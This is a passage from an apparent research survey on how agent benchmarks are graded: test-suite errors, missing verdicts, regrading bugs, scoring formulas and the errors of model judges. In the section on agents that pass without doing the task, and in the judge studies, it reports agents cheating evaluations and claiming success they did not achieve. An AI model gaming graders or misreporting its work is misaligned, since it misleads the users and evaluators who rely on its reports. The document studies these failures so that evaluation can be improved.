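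METR's margin of error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%, which comes from just 47 patches. With a sample that small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. The gap would then be between roughly 16 and 30 points, so its size is uncertain, but there is still a gap across the whole range. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The adjusted results were much the same.

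The maintainers rejected patches for failing to solve the issue, breaking other code, or poor code quality, such as ignoring the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied between models, which affects comparisons between them. Of the patches reviewed, 51 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 60 from Claude Opus 4 had passed the tests, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more from Opus 4. Much of Opus 4's improvement was in patches that passed the tests but failed on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only three more passing patches than Opus 4, but its code was better. GPT-5 passed about as many tests as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, but its code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models.

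Across the five models, acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. If this held, benchmarks would overstate how fast models are improving as well as how good they are now. METR calls the evidence weak. The standard error is 5.5 points, so the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level. When METR kept only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and on scikit-learn alone, acceptance rose faster than test scores.

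The study also assumes that maintainers would reject every patch that fails the tests. To check this, METR had them review 31 failing patches for 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. METR did not choose these patches at random, and even a random sample of that size would be consistent with a true rate as high as 19%. The check therefore does not rule out a rate like the 16.4% of the benchmark's tasks in which OpenAI found material faults. If the tests reject more good patches than METR assumed, the gap is smaller than 24 points.

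Whether maintainers would merge a patch is too demanding a standard for judging a test suite. Tests of a program's behaviour cannot detect needlessly long code, and the bug report doesn't require tidy code. The standard is also partly a matter of taste, since the maintainers rejected about a third of the fixes that their own projects had accepted. METR also gave the agents no chance to revise their patches, and it thinks better prompting could remove many of the quality problems.

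Some of the rejections do point to errors in the tests. The fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests are meant to check that a patch solves the issue and doesn't break other code. If the maintainers were right to reject a patch for failing on either count, the tests were wrong to accept it, which is not true of patches rejected for style. Wang and colleagues' estimate of 11% is therefore a better guide to how often SWE-bench's tests are wrong, though it is probably low. METR's figure is more useful to someone who takes a score of 60% to mean that the agent will resolve 60% of a project's real issues.

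### Agents that pass without doing the task

The patches in these studies mostly look like honest attempts that fell short. Other agents pass the check without doing the task. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts a model as cheating if it goes outside an evaluation's permitted scope or takes an action the rules forbid. It saw models do this without being prompted to cheat. NIST, the US standards agency, searched the records of past agent evaluations for cheating and confirmed by hand each successful case it reports. Both warn that their automatic searches may have missed cases.

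Zhu and colleagues showed that SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, would have given a perfect score to an agent that completed none of the jobs.

If one agent cheats more often than another, the grader may wrongly accept a larger share of its failures. Suppose two agents each complete 50 of 100 tasks, but one also cheats its way past the grader on 10 of the tasks it failed. The cheating agent scores 60% and the other scores 50%, although they are equally able. The grader's false-positive rate is 20% for the cheating agent and zero for the other, so an audit that sampled only the other agent's runs would find nothing wrong with the grader.

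## Missing grades, software faults and scoring formulas

Other software starts the grader when a run ends, reads its output, decides what to record if no verdict arrives, and combines the results of many tasks into one published score. The grading code also changes from one release to the next. A mistake at any of these steps can bias the score even if every verdict the grader gives is correct.

### Runs that never reach the grader

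τ-bench grades a run only when the conversation formally ends. That happens when the agent transfers the customer to a human, or when the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. If the agent stops in any other way, the grader never starts and the run keeps a score of zero.

This affected Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), whose founding paper, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, says its shared evaluation software eliminates common implementation bugs. HAL ran nine models on the airline tasks with two sets of agent software: Tool-Calling, which is specific to τ-bench, and Generalist, which works on many benchmarks. On the 41 of 50 tasks whose solution uses the database, Generalist scored 13 points lower overall and did worse with eight of the nine models. Making the agent software general-purpose seemed to reduce its performance substantially.

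In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) traced the gap to missing grades. When Generalist finishes, it sends the customer one closing message and exits. The simulated customer usually doesn't reply with the stop signal, so nothing triggers the grader's database comparison. The grader graded 98% of Tool-Calling's runs but only 51% of Generalist's. The ungraded runs stopped after a median of nine actions, so they had not hit a step limit.

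Liu replayed the agents' recorded actions in the benchmark's environment and scored them with τ-bench's own rule. The Generalist agent's score rose from 30% to 43%, level with the Tool-Calling agent, whose score barely changed.

Most of Generalist's gain came from tasks whose solution only looks up information. An agent that does nothing can pass these tasks, so some of the recovered runs may not have helped the customer. The evidence is stronger on tasks that require a change to the database, where Generalist's score rose from 28% to 33%. All 23 runs recovered there contain the required change, so HAL had recorded solved tasks as failures.

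Missing grades also distorted comparisons between models that used the same software. With Generalist, o4-mini rose from 18% to 38% and Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 20% to 32%, which reversed their order. The new order is uncertain too, because those figures come from only 82 and 41 runs.

### Counting runs without a verdict

A made-up case with a perfect grader isolates the effect of missing grades. Agents A and B each make 200 runs and succeed in 100. The grader receives all of A's runs but only 120 of B's. Of those 120 runs, 72 succeeded, and B's other 28 successes are among the 80 runs the grader didn't receive.

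| Treatment of B's 80 ungraded runs | B's score | Compared with A's 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 72 of 200 = 36% | A leads by 14 points |
| Leave them out | 72 of 120 = 60% | B leads by 10 points |
| Grade them | 100 of 200 = 50% | Tie |

Counting the ungraded runs as failures creates a differential error. The true-positive rate is 1 for A and 0.72 for B, yet an audit of the grader's actual verdicts would find no mistakes. Excluding the ungraded runs is no better here, because B's ungraded runs succeeded less often than its graded ones.

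HAL's data probably follow this pattern. If the grader also scored 51% of Generalist's runs on the 41 database tasks, then about 59% of the graded runs succeeded, compared with about 27% of the ungraded ones. Leaving out the ungraded runs would have replaced a false 13-point deficit with a false lead of about 16 points. Publishing the graded fraction beside each score would have exposed the problem.

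The best remedy is to obtain the missing verdicts. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a benchmark of program optimisation, never scores an infrastructure failure as zero. Eight agents had 768 scored runs and another 341 attempts that ended in API failures, cancellations or runtime errors. Those attempts were continued or rerun, and received no score. Runs were selected by completion time and status, not by score, because choosing among repeats by score would itself introduce bias. If a repeat also fails to produce a verdict, *AGIBenchmark* (2026) reports two bounds, one counting the missing runs as failures and the other counting them as successes. For agent B, the bounds would be 36% and 76%, too far apart to rank it against A.

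Agents cause some missing results themselves. *Accelerate Bench* counts running out of time or memory as failure. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, grades whatever the agent has produced when time runs out, and *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that 11.8% of the timed-out runs it graded pass. Automatically failing every timeout would reject those passing runs, though a benchmark that requires agents to finish on time could reasonably do so.

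Crashes don't always lower an agent's score much. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, tripling the resources available on Terminal-Bench cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks without significantly changing the score, because most of the crashing runs would have failed anyway. With even more resources, scores rose faster than errors fell, because the extra memory let the agent use methods that had previously been impossible. This meant the benchmark was measuring performance under different conditions.

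An agent may also finish without submitting anything. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) compares two GPT-4o agents on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-agent had no patch for 50 of the 500 tasks, and Agentless had none for four. Agentless leads by 15.6 points if missing patches count as failures and by 13.3 if they are left out. Counting them as failures suits someone who wants bugs fixed, while leaving them out suits someone interested in the quality of submitted patches, but readers need to know which method produced the score.

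Masters and colleagues examined 50 popular code repositories for evaluating or training agents, and none reported the number of failed, errored or skipped runs beside the main score. Most dropped such runs without showing a count. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark of social behaviour in games, at least states that an episode with missing or invalid actions scores zero.

### Misread results and mixed-up records

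A verdict can also be wrong because software misreads the grader's output. SWE-bench searches the test log for each test's name and result. In one Django task, a test's entry ran over two lines, and the software recorded the description "Regression for #9362" as the test's name. In another, it misread 55 of the tests that a patch must not break. Yu and colleagues found such errors in the test lists of 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Fixing the log-reading software exposed 79 wrong patches that had passed, nearly as many as the team's new tests caught.

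Judges' replies are harder to parse because their wording varies. Masters and colleagues found that evaluation libraries treat an unreadable reply in incompatible ways. OpenAI's Evals gives the judged answer the lowest available score, while FastChat, which scores chatbots, leaves that answer out of the average. If a judge's replies are unreadable more often for one agent than for another, Evals penalises that agent, while FastChat scores it on a different selection of answers.

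HAL had mixed up its records in two other ways. One involved τ-bench, whose grader replays the correct actions to find out what the final database should contain. The environment added these actions to the list that HAL saved as the agent's. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 public airline records. In 58 of these, the agent had made no tool calls, but the record showed the complete correct sequence. A person or judge who later graded these records could credit the agent with the grader's actions.

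HAL also counted the cost of some model calls twice, because its logs contained both the call and a wrapper around it. This doubled the listed cost of 44 of the 94 leaderboard rows that Liu could check. HAL's results page, *TAU-bench Airline*, listed $149.98 for a Claude Opus 4.1 run that cost $74.99. Because the error affected only about half of the rows checked, it distorted cost comparisons between them.

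Liu reported the three HAL faults on 3 September 2026. On 7 October a maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all three and added warnings to the leaderboard. The airline page now has a warning that Generalist's scores are lower bounds and not directly comparable with Tool-Calling's, along with an instruction to remove the grader's actions from the saved runs. As of 3 November, HAL had not changed the scores, costs or records, so people who had already copied them would not see the warnings.

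### New versions of the grader

Benchmark maintainers correct their graders, but old scores remain on the leaderboard. τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, has a command that regrades saved runs with new grading code. Liu used it to regrade public files with four versions of the code.

Release 1.0.1 corrected the grading of banking tasks. According to the release notes, scores were not comparable with earlier ones. In the runs Liu regraded, some failures became passes and no passes became failures. Among the 17 leaderboard entries, the update reversed the order of 4 of the 136 pairs and moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. The order changed because the old grader had wrongly failed some agents more often than others.

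Release 1.0.0 had changed the success criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. The release notes listed the changes but included no warning that older and newer scores might not be comparable. When Liu regraded 800 older runs, 77 verdicts changed, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. Models' scores changed by −7 to +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking.

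The telecom results were wrong. To regrade a run, the command must rebuild its environment, including the customer's tools. It recognised one special type of run, called solo mode, by looking for a single agent name. Four files came from an agent with a slightly different name, so the command rebuilt their environments without the customer's tools, and every replayed call to those tools failed. The command printed warnings but still reported scores, which were 59 to 82 points too low. One fell from 99% to 17%. A similar file with the expected agent name kept its original score, which confirms the cause. A volunteer had written a fix, but by 3 November the maintainers had neither merged it nor replied to Liu's report.

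Terminal-Bench now numbers its versions according to what users should do with old results. A change in the first number means they must run the agents again, a change in the second means they can regrade saved runs, and a change in the third means the old scores remain valid. The telecom case is a reason to check a regrade before trusting it, for example by publishing the verdicts that changed.

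An earlier Terminal-Bench update, version 2.1, fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. One task's faulty setup had left its tests without a correct answer to compare against, and its pass rate fell from 53% to 37% after the repair. Most of the large changes were increases, because the tests stopped rejecting valid solutions. Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code gained the most, at 12.1 points (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Buchanan and colleagues found that the ranking of 19 agents stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.958, though some agents moved by up to three places. They ran the agents separately on each version, so part of each change is due to chance.

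### One formula, many possible rankings

Even when every verdict is present and correct, someone has to choose how to combine them into a score. The choice matters most when results vary by degree, as in benchmarks that ask an agent to make a program faster.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, compared two of these. GSO counts the tasks on which an agent's patch is correct and at least as fast as a human reference patch. SWE-fficiency uses a ratio, r, which is the agent's speedup divided by the reference's speedup. It combines the ratios for N tasks with a harmonic mean:

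score = N ÷ (sum over all tasks of 1 ÷ r), where any r below 0.001 counts as 0.001

A task on which the agent matches the reference adds 1 to the sum. Doubling the reference's speedup adds 0.5, and no speedup can lower the sum by more than 1 per task compared with matching the reference. A task at the 0.001 floor adds 1,000. If an agent matches the reference on 497 of 498 tasks and hits the floor on the last, it scores 498 ÷ 1,497, or 0.33. An agent that achieves half the reference's speedup on every task scores 0.5 and ranks higher.

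The penalty for an incorrect patch also depends on how much the human's reference patch sped up the program. SWE-fficiency treats an incorrect patch as if the agent had changed nothing, which is a speedup of 1. The failure therefore adds 2 to the sum if the reference patch made the program twice as fast, and 500 if it made the program 500 times as fast.

Eight public submissions used the same agent software with different models. In each, the ten worst tasks made up between 58.5% and 82.8% of the sum. Chen and colleagues then recomputed the sum from the same task results, raising the floor from 0.001 to 0.5 so that no task could add more than 2.

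| Model | Official score | Official rank | Score with floor of 0.5 | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.225 | 1 | 0.904 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 0.157 | 2 | 0.867 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.155 | 3 | 0.952 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.148 | 4 | 0.944 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.116 | 5 | 0.767 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.106 | 6 | 0.818 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.102 | 7 | 0.888 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.031 | 8 | 0.613 | 8 |

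Six of the eight ranks changed, and 8 of the 28 pairwise orders flipped. The official scores imply sums of about 2,213 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 3,207 for Claude Opus 4.6. A single task at the floor can add slightly more than the difference of 994, so one very bad result could account for the whole lead. Opus 4.6 beat the reference on 258 tasks and Opus 4.5 on 212.

Different scoring formulas account for only part of the disagreement between the two benchmarks. Their official rankings order 9 of the 28 pairs differently, and scoring SWE-fficiency's results with GSO's rule reduces that to 6. The remaining differences come from the tasks and from how the agents performed on them.

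The 0.001 floor is defensible, because a team that installs patches without reviewing them may care more about rare disasters than typical speed. Chen and colleagues don't propose 0.5 as the correct value. GSO's rule is also debatable, since it gives no credit for a patch that achieves 99% of the reference's speedup. In both cases the software applies the rule its designers chose, and readers who know the rule can disagree with it.

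HAL's missing grades and the misread telecom files are faults because the software failed to apply the benchmark's rule. Nobody had decided that an airline agent should fail for ending a conversation in an unexpected way. A warning about such faults helps, but the scores also need correcting. When a score depends on a choice of scoring rule, there may be no single correct score. For example, Masters and colleagues rescored the same entries to MLE-Bench, a benchmark based on data-science competitions, under two definitions of success. The pass rate was 34.2% when an entry had to beat the median competitor and 13.3% when it had to win a gold medal.

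## How model judges misread what an agent did

A rule can query a database or run a test, but most model judges have only a record of the run. For a web task, the record usually contains the agent's actions, its stated reasons for them, and the final page, but no earlier pages. The judge must infer what was on the screen at each step, whether each action took effect, and whether the result meets every part of the request. A judge that relies on the agent's stated reasons to do this will repeat any mistakes in them.

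In other kinds of tasks, the judge lacks different information. In customer service, the conversation and tool calls show that the agent issued a refund, but the judge needs the company's policy to tell whether the agent should have. A judge that receives only a code patch has to predict what the code will do.

### Judges and experts on the same web tasks

Lù and colleagues measured how well judges evaluate agents' runs on web tasks. Their collection has 1,302 runs on 351 tasks from five benchmarks: WebArena, AssistantBench, WorkArena, its harder successor WorkArena++, and VisualWebArena, whose tasks depend on images. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL. An expert labelled every run. A second expert also labelled GPT-4o's WebArena runs, and agreement between annotators on those runs was 89.3%. The researchers set aside 196 runs for development and tested 12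 judges on the other 1,106.

No judge reached 70% precision overall. The most precise one, built on GPT-4o, accepted about 19% more runs than had succeeded. The benchmarks' own rules were more precise but rejected nearly half of the successful runs, so they accepted a third fewer runs than had succeeded. The GPT-4o judge's precision was 94.6% on WorkArena's basic tasks but 63.0% on both WorkArena++ and VisualWebArena. No judge was best on all five benchmarks.

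The researchers varied how they showed the final page to a GPT-4o mini judge to see which evidence mattered. The judge always received the goal, the actions and the agent's reasoning.

| Final page shown as | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% |
| Text outline | 61.5% | 86.1% |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% |
| Not shown | 60.7% | 73.9% |

The judge's precision was within four points of its best result even when it couldn't see the final page. It seems to have based most of its verdicts on the agent's actions and reasoning. Lù and colleagues suggest that showing both forms of the page distracts the judge, though some of these differences could be due to chance. The same judge was far worse at spotting unnecessary actions that could have unintended side effects. The experts confirmed only about 7% of the runs it flagged.

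Both the rules and the GPT-4o judge also reversed the ranking of two agents. The table shows their success rates on the three larger benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| WebArena | Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| WorkArena++ | GPT-4o | 18.4% | 11.5% | 4.6% |
| WorkArena++ | Qwen2.5-VL | 13.8% | 14.9% | 11.5% |
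| VisualWebArena | GPT-4o | 35.9% | 47.8% | 17.4% |
| VisualWebArena | Qwen2.5-VL | 21.7% | 34.8% | 17.4% |

The experts ranked GPT-4o above Qwen2.5-VL on all three benchmarks. The rules and the judge both ranked Qwen2.5-VL higher on WebArena and WorkArena++, even though the judge itself used GPT-4o. On WebArena, the judge overstated GPT-4o's success rate by 7.7 points and Qwen2.5-VL's by 19.3, which fits Li's finding that this judge's false-positive rate varied between agents. But the WebArena percentages correspond to only 78 runs per agent. GPT-4o led by seven runs according to the experts, while Qwen2.5-VL led by three under the rules and two under the judge, so none of these rankings is certain.

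### Four kinds of mistake

Lù and colleagues also read through cases that a GPT-4o judge had got wrong, and describe four common kinds of mistake.

Sometimes the agent misreads the page and the judge accepts the agent's account. In one case, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column. The Qwen2.5-VL agent opened the second item in the first row, an energy drink, and wrote in its reasoning that this item was in the requested position. The judge, which had no screenshot, agreed.

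An agent can also claim a success that it didn't achieve. In a WorkArena++ task, the agent had to filter some records by a unique ID. After several failed attempts, it stated that it had succeeded. The judge repeated this claim in its reasoning and passed the run, although the agent had never applied the filter.

Judges also miss details of the request. One user wanted to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent found the right one, Cocoa Puffs, but stopped after adding it to the cart. The judge wrote that the agent had purchased it.

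Finally, a judge may misinterpret an action. A user asked how long it takes to drive from an animal shelter in Pittsburgh to a nearby park. The agent got the travel time on screen but then chose the action that reports a task as impossible, so the user never got an answer. The judge accepted the run because the time was visible in the screenshot.

A screenshot would have shown the wrong product, and perhaps the missing filter. More evidence would not have helped in the cereal and travel-time cases, because the record already showed that the agent had neither bought the cereal nor answered the question.

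### A consistent judge that accepts almost everything

These agents and judges date from 2024 and 2025. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested a later judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, alongside older ones on customer service. Agents built on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini attempted 90 airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench. Each agent attempted each task three times under each of four safety settings, for a total of 2,160 runs. The benchmark's state-based scoring and a GPT-4.1 mini judge each graded every run. The judge saw the conversation and tool calls but not the company's policy or the answer key.

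The judge assessed each run twice and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, yet it agreed with the state-based scoring on only 56.2% of runs. The judge accepted 929 of the 1,007 runs that failed the state-based scoring, and rejected only 17 of the 1,153 that passed.

The judge therefore accepted 95.6% of all runs. A grader that accepted every run would have agreed with state-based scoring 53.4% of the time, almost as often as this judge did. The judge's Youden index against that scoring was about 0.06. Its consistency is also less impressive than it sounds, since two verdicts that each accepted 95% of runs at random would match about 90% of the time.

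A majority vote can't correct errors that recur like this. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) uses a majority vote to decide whether an agent has met each written subgoal, such as "Agent should enable Wifi". The vote makes the result more stable but not necessarily more accurate.

State-based scoring also makes mistakes, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 runs by hand without seeing any grader's verdict. They then weighted the sample to represent all 2,160 runs. On that basis, state-based scoring matched their labels for task success on 81.8% of runs and the judge on 58.4%. The judge wrongly accepted 39.9% of all runs and wrongly rejected 1.8%. Giving the judge the policy raised its agreement with the labels only to 62.2%.

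The labels are less certain for policy compliance than for task success. The two annotators' kappa was 0.31 on compliance and 0.69 on success. None of the main graders matched the annotators' final compliance labels better than a baseline that called every run compliant, which was right for 68.8% of runs.

### Forbidden changes to the database

Some of the accepted failures were serious. In one run, the agent cancelled an airline reservation at a customer's request, although the policy did not allow it. The conversation ended politely, and the judge passed the run. The annotators confirmed 11 runs in which the agent changed the database when it should not have, and found 55 runs that were correct in every respect. Im gave three models the full transcripts of these runs, with and without the policy.

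| Grader | Forbidden changes accepted (of 11) | Correct runs rejected (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |
| State-based scoring | 0 | 9 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |

The simple rule checks only whether the agent changed the database and whether the answer key called for any change. It scores perfectly in the first column because Im chose only runs that included a change the answer key did not expect, which left 11. A fairer test is the broader set of 53 runs in which the annotators thought the agent had mishandled the decision to change the database. The rule caught 24 of these, GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34, and the state-based scoring caught 40. Most of the errors the rule missed were expected changes with the wrong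 content or timing. The rule costs little to run because it makes no model calls, but someone must first specify which requests should lead to a change.

Giving the judges the policy had little effect on the two weaker ones, but it made GPT-5.6 Sol reject most of the correct runs. GPT-6 Sol was similarly strict in Li's study, where it also had the policy and rejected 79% of successful τ-bench conversations. Real policy breaches may explain some of those rejections, but that explanation is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, because Im's annotators had judged these 55 runs compliant. However, the annotators had agreed to assess compliance by the final state, so GPT-5.6 Sol may have penalised slips that the agent later corrected.

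Missing evidence can also cause wrong rejections. In some of Im's safety settings, a second model checked each proposed database change against the policy, but it saw only the first 800 characters of each recent message. In one retail run, it rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, mostly because it could not confirm that the order was still pending. The order's status appeared at character 950 of the tool's output. The main judge's transcripts were also shortened, but restoring the missing text barely changed its results.

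### Whether confident messages mislead judges

Agents often end a run by telling the customer that they have done what was asked. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) argues that judges take such messages as evidence of success. Advani calls a failed run a "false success" if the agent claims completion in its closing message, and an "honest failure" if it admits a problem or hands the customer over to a person. Using a search for typical phrases, Advani sorted 1,730 failed τ²-bench runs into 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 unclear cases. False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's.

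The phrase search does not check whether the message is true. If an agent refunds the wrong item and accurately reports the refund, the run still counts as a false success. A judge can detect this failure only if it has information about which item the agent should have refunded.

Advani asked five judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to separate false successes from real successes. Advani scored them by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more likely to have failed than a random real success. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. No judge scored above 0.65 with any prompt, even when the prompt included the full task specification with the expected actions.

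The runs contained signs of false success that a simple classifier could detect. Trained on word patterns in labelled runs, it scored about 0.83 on new tasks. The 10% of runs it ranked as most suspicious included 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the 10% chosen by the best judge. However, half of the runs the classifier flagged were false alarms, and its score fell to about 0.67–0.70 when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse.

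These results show that the judges missed many false successes, but they don't show that confident wording was the reason. Advani's main evidence for this explanation is that judges rated false successes as much more complete than honest failures. But in an honest failure the agent tells the judge it couldn't finish, so one would expect the judge to be surer of those failures.

Two further tests address the wording more directly. When Advani removed the closing message, Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC rose from 0.576 to 0.640, but the average gain across the five judges was only 0.03. In the other test, GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of honest failures as confident claims of completion and left the tool calls unchanged. For example, "I'm unable to process this refund" became a statement that the refund had gone through. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed their verdict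 on 11 of 45 runs. A false message can therefore sway a judge, but because the rewriting both removed an admission and added a claim, it is unclear which mattered more.

Li ran a larger randomised experiment on code, using 2,100 patches from 21 agent configurations that each worked on the same 100 SWE-bench issues. Each judge saw each patch in three versions of the prompt: the patch alone, the patch with the agent's final message, and the patch with a message the same agent had written about a different issue. The third version tests whether extra text from the agent affects the verdict regardless of what it says about the patch.

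Li had predicted that the agent's own message would make judges accept more failed patches. On average it did not.

| Judge | Change in acceptance of failed patches | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −1.5 points | −4.2 to +1.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.5 points | −2.8 to +1.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | +0.6 points | −1.8 to +3.5 |

The unrelated messages had no clear effect either. The intervals leave room for a small increase but make a large average effect unlikely.

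Both sets of results can hold because the judges had different evidence. Li's judges could read the patch, so a message saying that the bug was fixed added little. A judge of a web run without screenshots may have only the agent's account of what was on the page. Advani's rewrites also replaced admissions of failure with false claims, whereas Li added messages that the agents had written themselves. If coding agents usually report success whether or not their patches work, a judge learns little from the report and may ignore it.

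An average near zero can also hide effects in opposite directions. With Gemini as the judge, the change in false acceptances ranged from a 20-point fall for one agent to an 11-point rise for another. Li treats this result as exploratory because each agent had few failed patches and the other two judges showed no clear variation.

A judge can still be unreliable when the agent's final message is hidden. Advani's judges still performed poorly without it, and Li's judges accepted many failed patches in the main SWE-bench study, where they never saw a final message.

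### Judges with rubrics and subgoals

Model judges agree with people much more closely when they have detailed criteria for the task. In *ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 graded agents on 320 tasks in areas such as finance, travel and law. It scored every turn on whether the agent was pursuing the right goal, working efficiently, using the available information and checking its results. Each task had its own rubric, which described an average of 39 behaviours and the score each deserved. The judge's scores agreed with the average human ratings at a kappa of 0.85.

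That figure measures agreement on the quality of an agent's work, not on whether it completed the task. Process quality and task success had a correlation of 0.47 across runs, and one agent earned a perfect task score after a long series of irrelevant searches. The rubrics took a lot of work to write. Experts wrote them for 40 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 used those as examples to write the rest, and people reviewed the results. When four different models graded the same runs, their scores had an average correlation of 0.81, so the results don't depend heavily on the choice of judge. Judges that agree can still share errors, so the comparison with human ratings is the stronger evidence.

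*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing judgments of success. It divides 305 long desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals, each of which an agent must complete before starting the next. People labelled every step of the runs. The judge had to label the steps in the same way, but received the whole run in one request, with up to hundreds of screenshots. The table compares GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting with a second, independent human reviewer.

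| Judgment | GPT-5.6 Sol | Human reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal a step was aimed at | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Whether that subgoal was possible | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Whether the step made progress | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Whether the step completed the subgoal | 94.3 | 97.6 |
| Whether the agent ever completed the subgoal | 94.1 | 95.6 |
| Share of a task's subgoals completed | 93.0 | 96.0 |

The first four rows are F1 scores averaged over the possible answers, so a rare answer counts as much as a common one. The fifth is the percentage of subgoals judged correctly, and the last is 100 minus the average error in percentage points.

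GPT-5.6 Sol was nearly as good as a person at recognising completed work, but much worse at recognising when a subgoal was impossible, for example because a menu lacked the required option. People marked 15.3% of cases as impossible. The judge marked 5.1% with reasoning switched on and 9.7% with it off, so reasoning made it less likely to mark a case as impossible. Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out that these cases can be ambiguous, since the missing option might be in an unopened submenu. Human reviewers also agreed less often on impossibility than on completion, but they still did far better than the judge.

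The results on completion are much better than those on AgentRewardBench, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from newer models, because the OSWorld-Pro judge also had every screenshot and a list of subgoals that people had checked. The judge cost about 80 cents per run.

The judge would also be less reliable on a whole task than its accuracy on single subgoals suggests. Suppose an agent completes all nine subgoals of a task, which is close to the average number. If the judge is right about each subgoal 94.1% of the time and its errors are independent, it will recognise the complete success only about 58% of the time. The equivalent figure for the human reviewer is 67%. Errors probably cluster in difficult runs, which would raise both figures. Even so, a pass-or-fail verdict that depends on every subgoal is harder to get right than an estimate of how far the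 agent got.

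## Judge preferences and cues unrelated to task success

A judge can have all the evidence, read it correctly and still be swayed by something unrelated to whether the agent did its task. When a judge compares two answers side by side, their order can change the result. A pass-or-fail verdict on a single run avoids that problem, but it can still depend on which model produced the run, an earlier score left in the prompt, or someone else's opinion. Length and formatting may matter in both settings, though researchers have tested their effects mostly in side-by-side comparisons.

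### Order of presentation

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was among the first papers to report that a judge may favour an answer because of its position. One likely cause is that language models tend to give more weight to text near the start of their input. Researchers isolate the effect by showing a judge the same pair of answers twice, with the order swapped. A judge that picks whichever answer comes first both times has reversed its preference between the two.

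*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) ran this test on four judges, with 1,200 pairs each. When the judges had to name a winner, swapping the order reversed the result for 24% of pairs with GPT-OSS-120B and 53% with DeepSeek-V3.1. These rates reflect random choice as well as position bias, since a judge that always chose at random would reverse its result on about 50% of pairs without favouring either position.

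Judges differ in how strongly they favor an answer because of its position. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same position in both orders for 795 pairs of summaries, and chose the second position in 794 of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so for 106 pairs and chose the second position in 68, a much weaker preference. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50% for 21 judges. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B, and stronger models generally had smaller gaps.

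The order of the items in a rubric can affect a judge's grades even when it grades one run at a time and has no second answer to favour. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared rankings made with a fixed rubric order to rankings made with a balanced mix of orders. Even with the least biased judge, the top-ranked answer changed in 21% to 38% of cases.

### Length and formatting

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested length with 50 pairs, each containing an answer and a version about 2.8 times as long that was meant to add no facts. Each formatting pair presented the same content in plain prose and in markdown, with features such as headings and bullet points. The table gives the share of pairs on which a judge preferred the longer or formatted version, minus the share on which it preferred the other. A judge with no preference scores 0, and one that always prefers the longer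 or formatted version scores 1.

| Judge | Longer version | Formatted version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
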